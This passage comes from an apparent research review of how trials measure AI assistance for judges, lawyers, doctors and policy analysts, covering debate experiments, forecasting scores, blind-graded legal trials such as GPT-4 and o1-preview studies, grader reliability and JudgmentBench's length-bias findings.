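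Half of the participants had also read AI-written arguments for both options before the conversation. Reading them made no clear difference overall. These participants did better on the questions that the AI got wrong, which is the kind of benefit debate is supposed to provide, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

In the second study, which gave people more time and better tools, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions from the same fields over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75 percent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. The list did not help, as people who had it scored 73 percent and the others scored 74 percent.

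Ten more people did the research without any AI and also averaged 73 percent. Two of them outscored all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it points to an assistance effect near zero for people who can search the web, compared with a gain of 16 points in the first study, where people had no other source.

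Doing research online also made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who expects the AI to be right looks up its claims, finds several are true, and takes this as support for the conclusion. A judge checking an AI-drafted ruling could easily do the same, because the draft's citations may all be accurate even if its conclusion does not follow from them.

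### Forecasts

A forecasting question has an answer that can be checked later but that nobody knows yet. Participants cannot look it up, and it cannot be in the AI's training data. Forecasting is also a regular part of policy work, so the test is closer to the real task than a quiz about a short story.

Since forecasters give probabilities, researchers need a way to score them. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

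Brier score = (p − o)²

A lower score is better. Suppose an analyst says there is an 80 percent chance that unemployment will rise next year. She scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rises and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. If the chance really is 80 percent, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she had claimed to be certain, her expected score would have been worse, at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

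The score also works for questions that already have answers, and it makes the results of the COVID-19 experiment look less favourable. Rahman and colleagues report an average of 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than answering 50 percent to every question, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is considerably worse. People were right more often than not, but they were much too confident when they were wrong.

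*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) reports a forecasting trial with 991 participants and six questions. One group could consult an AI assistant designed to advise like a "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional forecasting record. Another group's assistant was deliberately overconfident and neglected base rates (how often similar events happen). The control group had a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions. Both stronger assistants improved accuracy by between 24 and 28 percent relative to the control group. Since every group had some AI, the trial measured the benefit of a stronger assistant over a weaker one.

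Surprisingly, an assistant designed to give poor advice helped almost as much as the good one. Perhaps talking through a question is useful even when the advice is flawed, or the flawed assistant still supplied facts that participants lacked. The ranking also depended heavily on one of the six questions. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41 percent and the flawed one by 29 percent.

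Researchers can learn a lot about forecasters from a trial with 991 people, but six questions are a very small sample of events. If every event has an 80 percent chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 80 percent will beat one who always says 70 percent by an average of only 0.01 on the Brier score. Researchers would need about 500 unrelated events to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. They could detect larger differences with fewer events, but they could easily miss a small improvement that an AI system makes to an expert's probabilities.

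Forecasts can settle part of a policy dispute, but even a perfect forecast would not settle a disagreement about values. The two economists who disagree about the minimum wage could predict, with or without AI, how many jobs a rise would eliminate, and a researcher could score their predictions a few years later. If the government never raises the wage, researchers would have to score the predictions another way, such as by comparing them with other people's forecasts.

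### From checkable questions to contested ones

The case for applying these results to contested questions is that it would be surprising if a kind of AI assistance led people to the truth wherever anyone can check but stopped working where no one can. Engineers reason similarly when they calibrate a scale on known weights before using it on unknown ones. Asking for sources and noticing what an advocate has left out are useful habits in any dispute.

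Courts in common-law countries rely on a similar idea, as Michael and colleagues point out. Each side has an advocate who tries to win, and the contest is supposed to bring out the best evidence. Critics reply that the outcome also depends on the advocates' skill and resources. An AI debate could reduce this problem by using the same model on both sides. But the courts' experience does not show that debate finds the right answer to contested questions, because those cases have no answer key either.

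The argument for transfer is strong for the factual parts of a contested question. If the defendant in the email dispute overstates the cost of the search, an AI opponent that finds the real figure in an invoice is doing what the honest debaters did with the stories.

These tests provide much weaker evidence on the rest of the question, partly because of how researchers choose their material. Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which every annotator with unlimited reading time had chosen the same answer and rated the question unambiguous. That is a sensible way to get a reliable answer key, but it removes the kind of disagreement that makes the right answer disputed.

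Some questions with an official answer are still ambiguous. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debaters rated the official answer as completely arguable about 10 percent of the time. The judge's best strategy in these cases was to guess what the question's writer had in mind. A judge ruling on a motion in court can't use this strategy, because there is no question writer with an answer in mind.

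A debate about a story can end when one side quotes the decisive sentence. But suppose one AI argues that five years of emails is too much to ask for, and another argues that it is reasonable. Both can accurately quote the rules, precedents and cost estimates without refuting each other. No quotation will settle how much weight the expense deserves, and if Hart is right that the law can leave such a matter open, the more persuasive AI would win.

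True claims are not always more persuasive than false ones, even on factual questions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI systems were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people had little confidence in their own answer. False claims were relatively less persuasive when people were already confident of the truth. Judges facing a hard motion are more likely to have little confidence in their own answer.

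Several of the researchers are cautious about whether their results will transfer. Michael and colleagues warn that debate may behave differently on political or ethical issues, and that an AI could persuade a judge to frame the question in a way that works against the judge's own interests. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the methods that do well in their experiments may work only where the truth is available. Elasky and colleagues call transfer to less verifiable fields a hypothesis that needs further work.

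Carro and colleagues tested a much smaller generalization. After a debate on one question, they asked some participants a different question about the same topic. For example, a person might read a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy rose from 51 to 58 percent. The researchers describe this as transfer, but chance could easily explain a rise of that size. Until debate is shown to help with a related factual question, there is little basis for assuming that it helps with a dispute over values.

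Better evidence could come from disputes that experts have since settled. Researchers could collect medical questions that later trials resolved, including some on which specialists had been nearly unanimous and others on which they had split almost evenly. Participants would see only the earlier evidence and use an AI model trained before the answer was known. Researchers would then compare the effect of assistance on the two groups of questions. Because the later trials would supply the correct answers, a smaller effect on the divisive questions could not be the result of scoring against a divided panel. If the effect persisted on those questions, the case that it transfers to disputed questions would be considerably stronger, at least for disputes about facts.

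Disputes over values would need a different test, because no later trial will settle them. Researchers could rank several AI assistants by how much they help on checkable questions, then have judges use them on contested motions. Graders with opposing legal outlooks would score the rulings without knowing which assistant the judge had used. If judges using the top-ranked assistants wrote the rulings that both camps scored highest, that would be good evidence that an assistant's helpfulness on checkable questions carries over to disputed ones. If only one camp preferred those rulings, the assistants might just be pushing judges toward that camp's views.

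## Randomised trials scored by blind expert graders

When a question has no answer key, researchers can ask experts to grade the finished work. The researchers recruit professionals or students, write assignments that resemble the real job, and choose at random who may use AI. Participants hand in a memo, a contract or a treatment plan, which the experts grade blind against a rubric.

Law professors mark exams in much the same way. Two students can reach opposite conclusions about a hard case and both deserve an A. A grader could likewise prefer Judge B's order on the emails to Judge A's because it deals properly with the cost estimates, without claiming to know how many years of emails an order should cover. But the graders' marks become the reference standard, with the usual risk of shared error, and graders often disagree with one another.

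### GPT-4 on four legal assignments

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe their experiment as the first randomised trial of how a large language model affects people's legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, 59 students and recent graduates of the University of Minnesota's law school watched about two hours of training videos on GPT-4 and then completed four assignments:

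- a complaint to open a lawsuit in federal court, with a limit of five hours
- a two-page contract between a homeowner and a house painter, with a limit of two hours
- a page of an employee handbook on the right to take breaks to pump breast milk, with a limit of one hour
- a memo advising a client whether to put a warning label on a product that contains an allergen, with a limit of five hours

One randomly chosen group used GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, and the other used it for the handbook and the memo. Each participant did all four assignments once, two with GPT-4 and two without. For each assignment, one author marked all the work, using a rubric written beforehand and without knowing who had used GPT-4. The marks are on the American four-point scale, where a B+ is about a third of a point above a B.

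| Assignment | Without GPT-4 | With GPT-4 | Difference | Published 95% interval | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | +0.17 | −0.03 to 0.37 | 24% |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | +0.24 | 0.07 to 0.41 | 32% |
| Handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | +0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 | 21% |
| Memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | −0.07 | −0.34 to 0.18 | 12% |

The interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Based on the published figures, only the contract shows an improvement that would rarely occur by chance.

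Even that may claim too much, because the intervals look too narrow. Each row compares about 30 students with about 30 others. The contract marks had a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 0.56 without GPT-4 and 0.40 with it, so the usual formula gives a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.56²/30 + 0.40²/30) = 0.25

The interval would then run from about −0.01 to 0.49. All four published intervals are about as wide as one would expect with twice as many students. Unless some adjustment explains this, chance could account for every difference in quality in the table. On the same calculation, however, the time savings remain distinguishable from chance for every task except the memo.

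The memo is also the assignment closest to what judges and policy analysts do, because it asked for advice on a question with arguments on both sides. Choi and colleagues describe GPT-4's effect on memo scores as near zero. But with so few students, the data are also compatible with GPT-4 lowering scores by a whole step on the grading scale or raising them by nearly that much.

The instructions make the marks harder to interpret. Participants earned a flat $300 and were told to imagine a client who wanted a low bill, so they were supposed to stop as soon as they would be comfortable handing the work to a supervisor. Someone with a good AI draft could either write a better contract or finish sooner. If most people chose to finish sooner, the marks understate how much GPT-4 could have improved quality. A trial that made both groups work for the same length of time would show how AI affects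 quality when time is fixed, which might be more relevant to judges with a fixed number of hours per case.

Choi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 helped weaker students most on the complaint and the contract. They estimated how strongly a student's unassisted mark on one assignment predicted their mark on another. Without AI, a student who scored one point lower than a classmate on the contract tended to score 0.66 lower on the complaint. Among students who wrote the complaint with GPT-4, a one-point gap on other, unassisted work predicted a gap of only 0.16 on the complaint, which is consistent with weaker students gaining more from the AI.

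The same pattern would appear even if GPT-4 helped everyone equally, as long as complaints and contracts call for similar skills. The students who used GPT-4 on the complaint had also used it on the contract, so the researchers had to predict their marks from the handbook and the memo. Marks on those two assignments may be poor predictors in general. Among students who wrote both unaided, they barely predicted each other, with slopes of 0.01 and 0.29. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume every assignment predicts the others equally well.

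A narrower kind of help also affected speed and quality differently. Nielsen, Skylaki and Norkute (2024), in *Building a better lawyer*, gave 206 law students AI-written summaries of legal complaints or AI highlighting of the important passages. Highlighting cut the time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, but summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The result for summaries may differ with current models, which could matter to judges who rely on AI summaries.

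### Better writing and better law

The next trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), tested two stronger tools. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early example of a model that reasons at length before it answers, and Vincent AI is a commercial legal product that bases its answers on sources it looks up in a database. In October 2024, 127 students at the Universities of Minnesota and Michigan each did six assignments, two with o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two without AI. Three groups rotated through these conditions so that every assignment was done under all three.

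The assignments were an email to a client, a memo for a partner, an analysis of a complaint, a non-disclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate two cases, and a persuasive letter about whether a former employee could work for a competitor. According to the trial's entry in a public registry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), law professors marked each piece from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. The overall mark was the average of the five.

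Each tool raised the overall mark on four of the six assignments. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives the gains as roughly 10 to 28 percent for o1-preview and 8 to 15 percent for Vincent AI. Both tools helped with the memo, the complaint analysis and the motion. The persuasive letter improved only with o1-preview and the client email only with Vincent AI, as Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports.

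Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement. Law Quadrangle (2025), the magazine of Michigan's law school, summarises the results as gains in litigation work but not in transactional work. However, GPT-4 had seemed most useful a year earlier on the house painter's contract. One contract per trial is too few to support a general claim about contracts.

The five separate marks are more informative than the average. Organisation, clarity and professionalism improved on several assignments with both tools. Analysis improved on three of the six assignments with o1-preview, a gain not clearly seen with GPT-4 or Vincent AI. Accuracy hardly changed. It clearly improved only when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document, the complaint, and it fell on one assignment with Vincent AI.

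Three of the five criteria concern how the work reads. If an assistant raises each of those three scores by one point, lowers accuracy by one point and leaves analysis unchanged, the overall mark rises by (3 − 1) / 5 = 0.4 points. A supervising partner who plans to check the law anyway may welcome that result, since a clear memo is quicker to check, but a litigant would not want a judge to accept less accuracy in return for clearer writing.

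Clear prose could also have raised the marks for analysis, because graders who enjoy reading a memo may give it credit for its thinking. A strong halo effect of this kind would probably have raised the marks for accuracy too, but mostly they did not rise. This is some evidence that o1-preview deepened the analysis, though graders may find accuracy easier to judge independently of style.

The trial on default judgments fits this pattern. Its authors think it may be the first on a legal task to find substantial gains in both speed and accuracy. Highlights and citations showed reviewers where to look in the creditor's papers. In both trials, accuracy rose on checkable questions about documents that participants already had.

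Made-up facts and cases were rare in all three conditions. Graders found 11 in the work done with o1-preview, three with Vincent AI and four without AI, in about 254 pieces of work per condition. If the risk were the same in all conditions, a gap as large as 11 to four would occur by chance about one time in eight. The comparison with unaided students is still useful because people tend to discuss AI errors without considering the errors lawyers make on their own.

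The most quoted results concern productivity, which the researchers defined as the overall mark divided by the minutes spent. An earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports gains of 34 to 140 percent for o1-preview, and the published version reports 50 to 130 percent across the two tools. The upper figures are surprisingly large. In the earlier version, o1-preview raised quality by at most 28 percent and cut time by at most 28 percent. Even if both happened on one assignment, the average mark divided by the average time would rise by only 1.28 / 0.72 − 1 = 78 percent. The 140 percent figure may come from averaging each student's own ratio, which gives a lot of weight to a few students who finish very quickly.

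Marks per minute is also a strange measure for contested questions because it can rank a quick ruling above a better one that took longer, though few people would prefer the quick one. A ruling that earns 3 out of 7 after ten minutes has a productivity of 0.30, while one that earns 7 out of 7 after an hour has a productivity of 0.12.

Two other details affect how far to trust the results. The researchers registered the trial on 20 December 2024, more than six weeks after it ended. Late registration does less than advance registration to stop researchers from choosing whichever outcome came out well. OpenAI and vLex, which owns Vincent AI, provided free access to the tools but no money. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, the funding came from two law firms and the two law schools.

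Students' own impressions would have been a poor substitute for the grading. They thought o1-preview was better for speed and Vincent AI for quality, but o1-preview improved quality more. In the earlier GPT-4 trial, however, students correctly ranked the assignments by how much the AI helped.

### What students can do after the AI is gone

Someone can write a good memo with an AI assistant without understanding the law better. If an assistant weakens a judge's reasoning, the harm will appear later, perhaps at a hearing where the judge has to think without it. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz tested for this kind of harm at Minnesota in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, which they posted on 5 April 2026, according to Midwest Frontier AI.

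About 100 second- and third-year law students did four tasks in order, as Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes:

| Task | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Write a memo that summarises the law from a packet of materials | AI | no AI |
| Answer multiple-choice questions on the materials | no AI | no AI |
| Write a memo that applies the materials to a set of facts | no AI | no AI |
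| Revise the second memo | AI | AI |

The first row measures ordinary assistance. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that students with AI produced summaries that were 50 to 70 percent better, and finished sooner. The middle rows measure what they retained. Early use of AI did not reduce comprehension, and the students who had used it wrote better second memos without it. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* notes that this surprised the researchers, who suggest that the AI gave students a firmer grasp of the governing rules, which they could then apply on their own.

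That explanation is plausible, but a commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports offers another (*Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?*, 2026). Students had 75 minutes for the first memo. If this was too short to absorb the packet unaided, the control group began the later tasks at a disadvantage that a longer limit would have removed. The result would then apply to lawyers working under time pressure, as many do. Running the same trial with a 75-minute limit for some students and a four-hour limit for others would show how much the deadline mattered.

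The trial also covers only one sitting with one packet, so it cannot test the fear that years of relying on AI will weaken legal reasoning. The researchers leave open how sustained use affects learning.

When everyone revised the second memo with AI, students with weak drafts tended to improve and some with strong drafts did worse. Minnesota Law interprets this as AI replacing careful thought. This finding would be important for judges, most of whom presumably start with strong drafts.

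However, imperfect grading can produce the same pattern by itself. Some memos get a high mark partly because the grader was generous, and a second grading is unlikely to be as generous to the same memos. If r is the correlation between two gradings of the same work and the spread of marks stays the same, then:

expected second mark = average + r × (first mark − average)

If the average score is 5 out of 7 and the correlation between first and second scores is r = 0.6, memos that first got a 7 will average 6.2 the second time, and memos that got a 3 will average 3.8. Because of this regression to the mean, strong drafts appear to get worse and weak ones to improve even if nobody has changed a word.

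A control group that revised without AI would have separated the AI's effect from this one, but every student had AI for the last task. Researchers could also have two people mark the first drafts, use one set of marks to sort students into strong and weak, and measure the change from the other set. Until someone does this, the claim that AI revision harms good work deserves less confidence than the result on the first memo, which comes from a randomised comparison.

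### Panels and rubrics in medicine

Medical researchers have run similar trials with practising doctors. They fix the standard before the participants start work, commonly in one of two ways.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues asked professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The radiologists reported the probability of each possible finding. The researchers scored each reading by how far it was from the assessment of a panel of specialists.

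This method needs no blind graders, because a computer can calculate the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's, but the panel must make the contested judgment instead. By this standard, the clinical history improved the radiologists' readings, but AI predictions did not reliably do so. The researchers concluded that radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's information and did not account for its overlap with their own.

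Probabilities are less useful when the question is what to do for a patient. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage them. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. Because management questions often have several defensible answers, experts wrote a scoring rubric for each case. Graders then scored the answers without knowing which doctors had used GPT-4.

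Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it. Unlike the doctors, the law students mainly saved time. The instructions may explain part of this difference, because the students were asked to keep a client's bill down and the doctors were not.

A rubric decides some disputes before grading starts. If it gives points only for offering a frail patient surgery, the trial measures agreement with experts who favour surgery, whereas a rubric that also gives points for discussing the alternative lets a doctor who argues well for either option score highly. Readers therefore need to see the rubric as well as the score. A rubric with many items may also favour AI-assisted answers because they mention more things, which is one reason some researchers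 ask graders to compare whole pieces of work instead.

### Policy advice

There seem to be very few trials in which civil servants or policy analysts write advice with and without AI and experts grade it blind. This gap is serious because a briefing for a minister combines facts, predictions and value judgments in a way that few legal exercises do. The closest substitutes come from business.

Choi and colleagues describe two randomised trials scored by blind expert graders. In one, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals, including grant writers, data analysts and managers, two short writing tasks such as a press release or a brief report. Half could use ChatGPT on the second task, and they worked faster and wrote better than the other half. Among those with ChatGPT, people who had done poorly on the first task improved most.

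Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants at Boston Consulting Group a larger set of tasks. When the consultants developed ideas for new products, GPT-4 raised performance by 43 percent among those who had started in the bottom half and by 17 percent among those in the top half. The ideas developed with GPT-4 were also more alike. On a problem that required combining figures with evidence from interviews, AI helped much less, and consultants who accepted its output without question did worse than those without AI.

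The consultants' interview problem is closer to policy work than writing a press release is. An analyst who has to reconcile a spreadsheet with what hospital managers say about waiting times could easily accept a fluent answer that ignores half the evidence. But the researchers considered one answer to the interview problem correct, and there is no such answer when a minister has to choose between shorter waits and lower taxes.

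In policy work, marks would understate the harm from the loss of variety. A grader who reads one memo at a time can rate each of 20 similar memos highly, but a department that receives all 20 learns less than it would from five different proposals. Researchers would have to measure variety across the whole set of memos. The law professors who graded the GPT-4 trial did not notice identical-looking work, but they made no systematic comparison.

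A direct trial would not be difficult to design. A ministry could give 200 analysts the same real question that has already been decided, such as whether to extend a rural bus subsidy, and the file as it stood when the decision was due. Half would write a two-page recommendation with AI and half without. Former officials from more than one party would grade the papers blind, giving separate marks for factual accuracy, coverage of the options and the recommendation itself.

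### Students, control groups and ageing results

Most of the legal trials use students because lawyers are expensive, as one researcher who studies AI in legal work told Paskov and colleagues. The four assignments in the GPT-4 trial took each person nearly eight hours, and Choi and colleagues estimate that a much larger sample would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A recent trial in Pakistan used judges instead of students.

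The substitution could distort the results in either direction. If AI mainly supplies knowledge that beginners lack, experienced judges will gain less than students do. If the main danger is that AI makes confident mistakes, experienced judges may gain more, because they are better at noticing them. The participants had also volunteered for a study of AI, and Choi and colleagues note that these volunteers were probably more comfortable with the technology than the average lawyer.

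The assignments were also simpler than real work. The researchers supplied the cases for the client memo and the terms of the contract. A judge has to decide which facts to believe and which precedents matter, often over months, and may change their mind after hearing the parties. A five-hour exercise does not show whether AI makes a judge more or less willing to reconsider.

Control groups are becoming a problem of their own. A drug company can keep its drug away from the control group, but anyone with internet access can open a chatbot. The students in the GPT-4 trial worked at home on their own schedule, so the researchers had to rely on their honesty. If a share c of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI group, then:

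measured effect = (1 − c) × true effect

With 20 percent cheating, a true gain of 0.7 points would be measured as 0.56. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues that they deal with this by monitoring computers, lending out restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to cheating and be excluded from the analysis. Excluding them can bias the result, because the people who cheat may be the ones who found the assignment hardest.

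Even if the control group obeys a ban on AI, it may no longer represent ordinary practice. If most lawyers already use AI at work, comparing a new assistant with no AI measures its benefit over a way of working that is disappearing. A court deciding whether to buy a specialised legal tool would learn more from a trial in which the control group keeps its ordinary chatbot. The measured gain would probably be smaller, so researchers would need more participants to detect it.

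The assistant can also change during the trial. One researcher who was preparing a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun to refuse many more requests after an update. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result describes a mixture of two systems. If some participants finish before the update and others after it, differences between participants become harder to interpret. To avoid these problems, researchers need the company to keep one version fixed until the trial ends.

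Trials take so long to publish that their results are old when they appear. Students in the GPT-4 trial used the system in mid-2023, when they could paste in only two or three pages of text at a time, and the results came out in a journal in November 2024. The o1-preview trial ran in October 2024, and its results appeared in 2026. Repeating a trial with a new model requires new participants, whereas a software benchmark can be rerun overnight. People also get better at using AI between trials, so a larger effect in a later trial might come from the users, the model or both.

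Paskov and colleagues' interviewees point out that this problem is worse for safety decisions. To judge whether releasing a model would help attackers, a company needs to predict what people will do with it after years of practice, but a trial measures what recent recruits can do with it at the time. They interviewed 16 of the 53 researchers they approached, and only one worked at an AI company, so the problems inside companies may be different.

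Better recruitment would not change the fact that graders see only the document, not the decision behind it. Two memos on the allergen can both be well organised and cite the right cases, even if one advises the client to add a warning label and the other advises against it. If GPT-4 had persuaded ten more students to recommend the label, the average mark could have stayed the same, despite the difference to customers with allergies.

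An AI assistant might leave the quality of orders on email searches unchanged while moving the typical order from five years to one. For a court, that shift could matter more than any difference in grades. Researchers can detect it easily by recording each participant's conclusion next to the grade and comparing the two groups' conclusions. They would still need to decide whether the shift was an improvement, and the graders may be as divided on that as the judges.

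## How far the graders can be trusted

Researchers can test graders by giving several of them the same memo and comparing their judgments. They can also show graders two memos, one clearly better than the other, and check whether they pick the better one. The second test does not work on contested questions, because experts have not agreed in advance which memo is better.

### How far human graders agree

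In a 1968 study, 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. According to Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, one professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect. The average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. A standard formula connects the two numbers. If one grader's reliability is r, then for the average of k graders:

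reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.58, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.96 for 17 graders and 0.81 for three. In the Minnesota trial of GPT-4, a single grader marked each assignment, so the marks were probably quite noisy, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

Averaging removes only the errors that graders make independently. Nagl cites studies in which answers received higher marks when they were longer, used more legal jargon or were written more neatly. If all 17 professors favor long essays, averaging their marks will not reduce that bias.

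Detailed instructions make graders' marks more consistent. On one German mock exam, the highest and lowest marks for the same script were on average 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale, even though all 15 or 16 graders had the same model solution. On another, the spread was 5.25 points among graders without a points scheme and 2.94 among graders with one. But whoever writes the scheme may decide a disputed legal question by doing so. German courts guard against this by forbidding examiners to mark a defensible and well-argued solution as wrong, although examiners may give it fewer points than a stronger one.

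### Turning choices into a scale

A grader with a rubric scores one memo at a time against set criteria. In a pairwise comparison, the grader reads two memos and picks the better one. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone argued in 1927 that people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at scoring one. Comparison may also capture qualities such as persuasive force, which lawyers recognise more easily than they can define.

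The Bradley–Terry model turns many such choices into scores. It gives each memo a strength θ and assumes that:

probability that A beats B = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

Suppose graders prefer memo A to memo B three times out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's strength exceeds B's by ln 3 = 1.10. If they prefer B to memo C two times out of three, B's strength exceeds C's by ln 2 = 0.69. Only differences matter, so C can be set at 0, which puts B at 0.69 and A at 1.79. The model then implies that graders will prefer A to C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86 percent of the time. Researchers can check this by asking graders to compare A and C directly.

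The check matters because a single scale assumes that graders share roughly one idea of quality. Suppose one grader ranks the memos A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The model gives all three memos the same strength, just as it would if the graders had tossed coins, so anyone who saw only the scores wouldn't know that the graders held firm, conflicting opinions.

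### JudgmentBench

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting replies to the arguments in an opponent's brief. The tasks came from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms and employs one of the researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. The researchers instructed it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. They generated 50 versions of each answer at each level, then recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

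| | Pairwise | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single comparisons that match the intended order | 67% | 54% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when one of them is random. With 30 tasks, random orders would produce an average correlation of at least 0.15 more than one time in ten, so the rubric result in the first row is hard to distinguish from chance.

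Pooling votes explains the difference between the pairwise results in the first two rows. Each pair of levels on a task received about 17 votes. If every lawyer independently picks the intended answer 67 percent of the time, the majority of 17 will pick it 93 percent of the time. Accuracy in a trial with only one or two graders per memo should therefore be closer to the second row. Pooling helped the rubrics much less, because more scores only give a more precise estimate of what the rubric rewards, which may not be what the researchers varied.

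The rubrics failed mainly because most of their criteria did not separate the answers. On a single criterion, answers from two different levels received the same points about three-quarters of the time. Different rubrics might do better.

A larger limitation is that the researchers created the quality levels themselves, so graders who recover the intended order have noticed a deliberate difference. Because all six qualities rose and fell together, the lawyers never had to choose between a cautious memo that covers everything and a bold one that takes a clear position. Judging disputed work usually requires that kind of choice. To run this test on the email dispute, the researchers would first have to decide whether one year or five is the excellent answer.

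Yang and colleagues did run a version in which answers were strong on some qualities and weak on others, but only an AI system, GPT-5.4, graded those answers. They still defined the better answer as the one with the higher average across the six qualities, weighting each equally. Lawyers who weigh the qualities differently could rank the answers the other way without making a mistake.

The results by seniority may be a sign of this. Lawyers with four to seven years of experience picked the intended answer in 74 percent of pairs, but those with 20 years or more picked it in only 56 percent. The senior lawyers may have read less carefully, or they may have a different and better idea of good legal work. The experiment does not show which, because the researchers scored everyone against their own order and only seven lawyers reported 20 or more years of experience.

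Nagl also defends rubrics against this result. He points out that nobody had checked the JudgmentBench rubrics against graded answers, and that real answers differ in which issues they cover, a difference rubrics record well. He cites a study by Cope and colleagues of 205 student answers from four US law-school exams. GPT-5 graded the answers with the professor's rubric, and its grades matched the professor's no better when it compared answers in pairs than when it scored them one at a time. This suggests that a grader with a good rubric may lose little by using it to score answers rather than compare them. The study is weaker evidence about human graders. Nagl also acknowledges that his work developing rubric-based graders may influence his interpretation.

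In a trial of AI assistance, a pairwise preference is enough to show that graders like the assisted memos more, but not whether they like them for their legal analysis or their formatting, or whether either memo was good enough to send to a client. Researchers who also need to know this could ask for a pairwise choice first and a rubric score afterwards, though this would take more of the graders' time.

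### What length does to a preference

In JudgmentBench, the answer at the higher level was longer in 99.3 percent of pairs, and excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones, so lawyers might have been choosing answers for their length.

The researchers tested this by bringing back 12 of the lawyers for another 300 comparisons. They kept each excellent answer and had Claude rewrite the weaker answer to be longer. The excellent answers had won 70.3 percent of these comparisons the first time, but won only 43.7 percent after the rewrite.

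To split the original advantage into two parts, let L be the percentage points that come with being longer and Q the points that come from everything else. If being shorter hurts as much as being longer helps, then:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the advantage is associated with length. The remaining 7 points are uncertain, with an interval from 0.7 to 13.2. If length were balanced, the lawyers would pick the excellent answer 57 percent of the time, slightly above the 54 percent for rubrics. But the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and the lawyers did not score the rewritten answers with rubrics.

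Some of this may not be bias. A memo that deals with more exceptions has to be longer, and Claude may have added useful analysis when it lengthened the weaker answers. The lawyers also didn't simply pick the longer text. If they had, their choices would have matched the intended order more often, almost every time. Still, a preference for the longer of two legal texts is weak evidence that its legal analysis is better.

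Length is a particular problem in trials of AI assistance because using AI can lead people to write more. If graders tend to favour whichever memo they read first, researchers can randomise the order to cancel out that tendency, but they can't randomise length in the same way. A strict word limit for both groups would help, although it would also hide any benefit that comes from covering more points. Alternatively, researchers can report the result separately for pairs of memos of similar length.

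### Law professors who preferred the AI's answers

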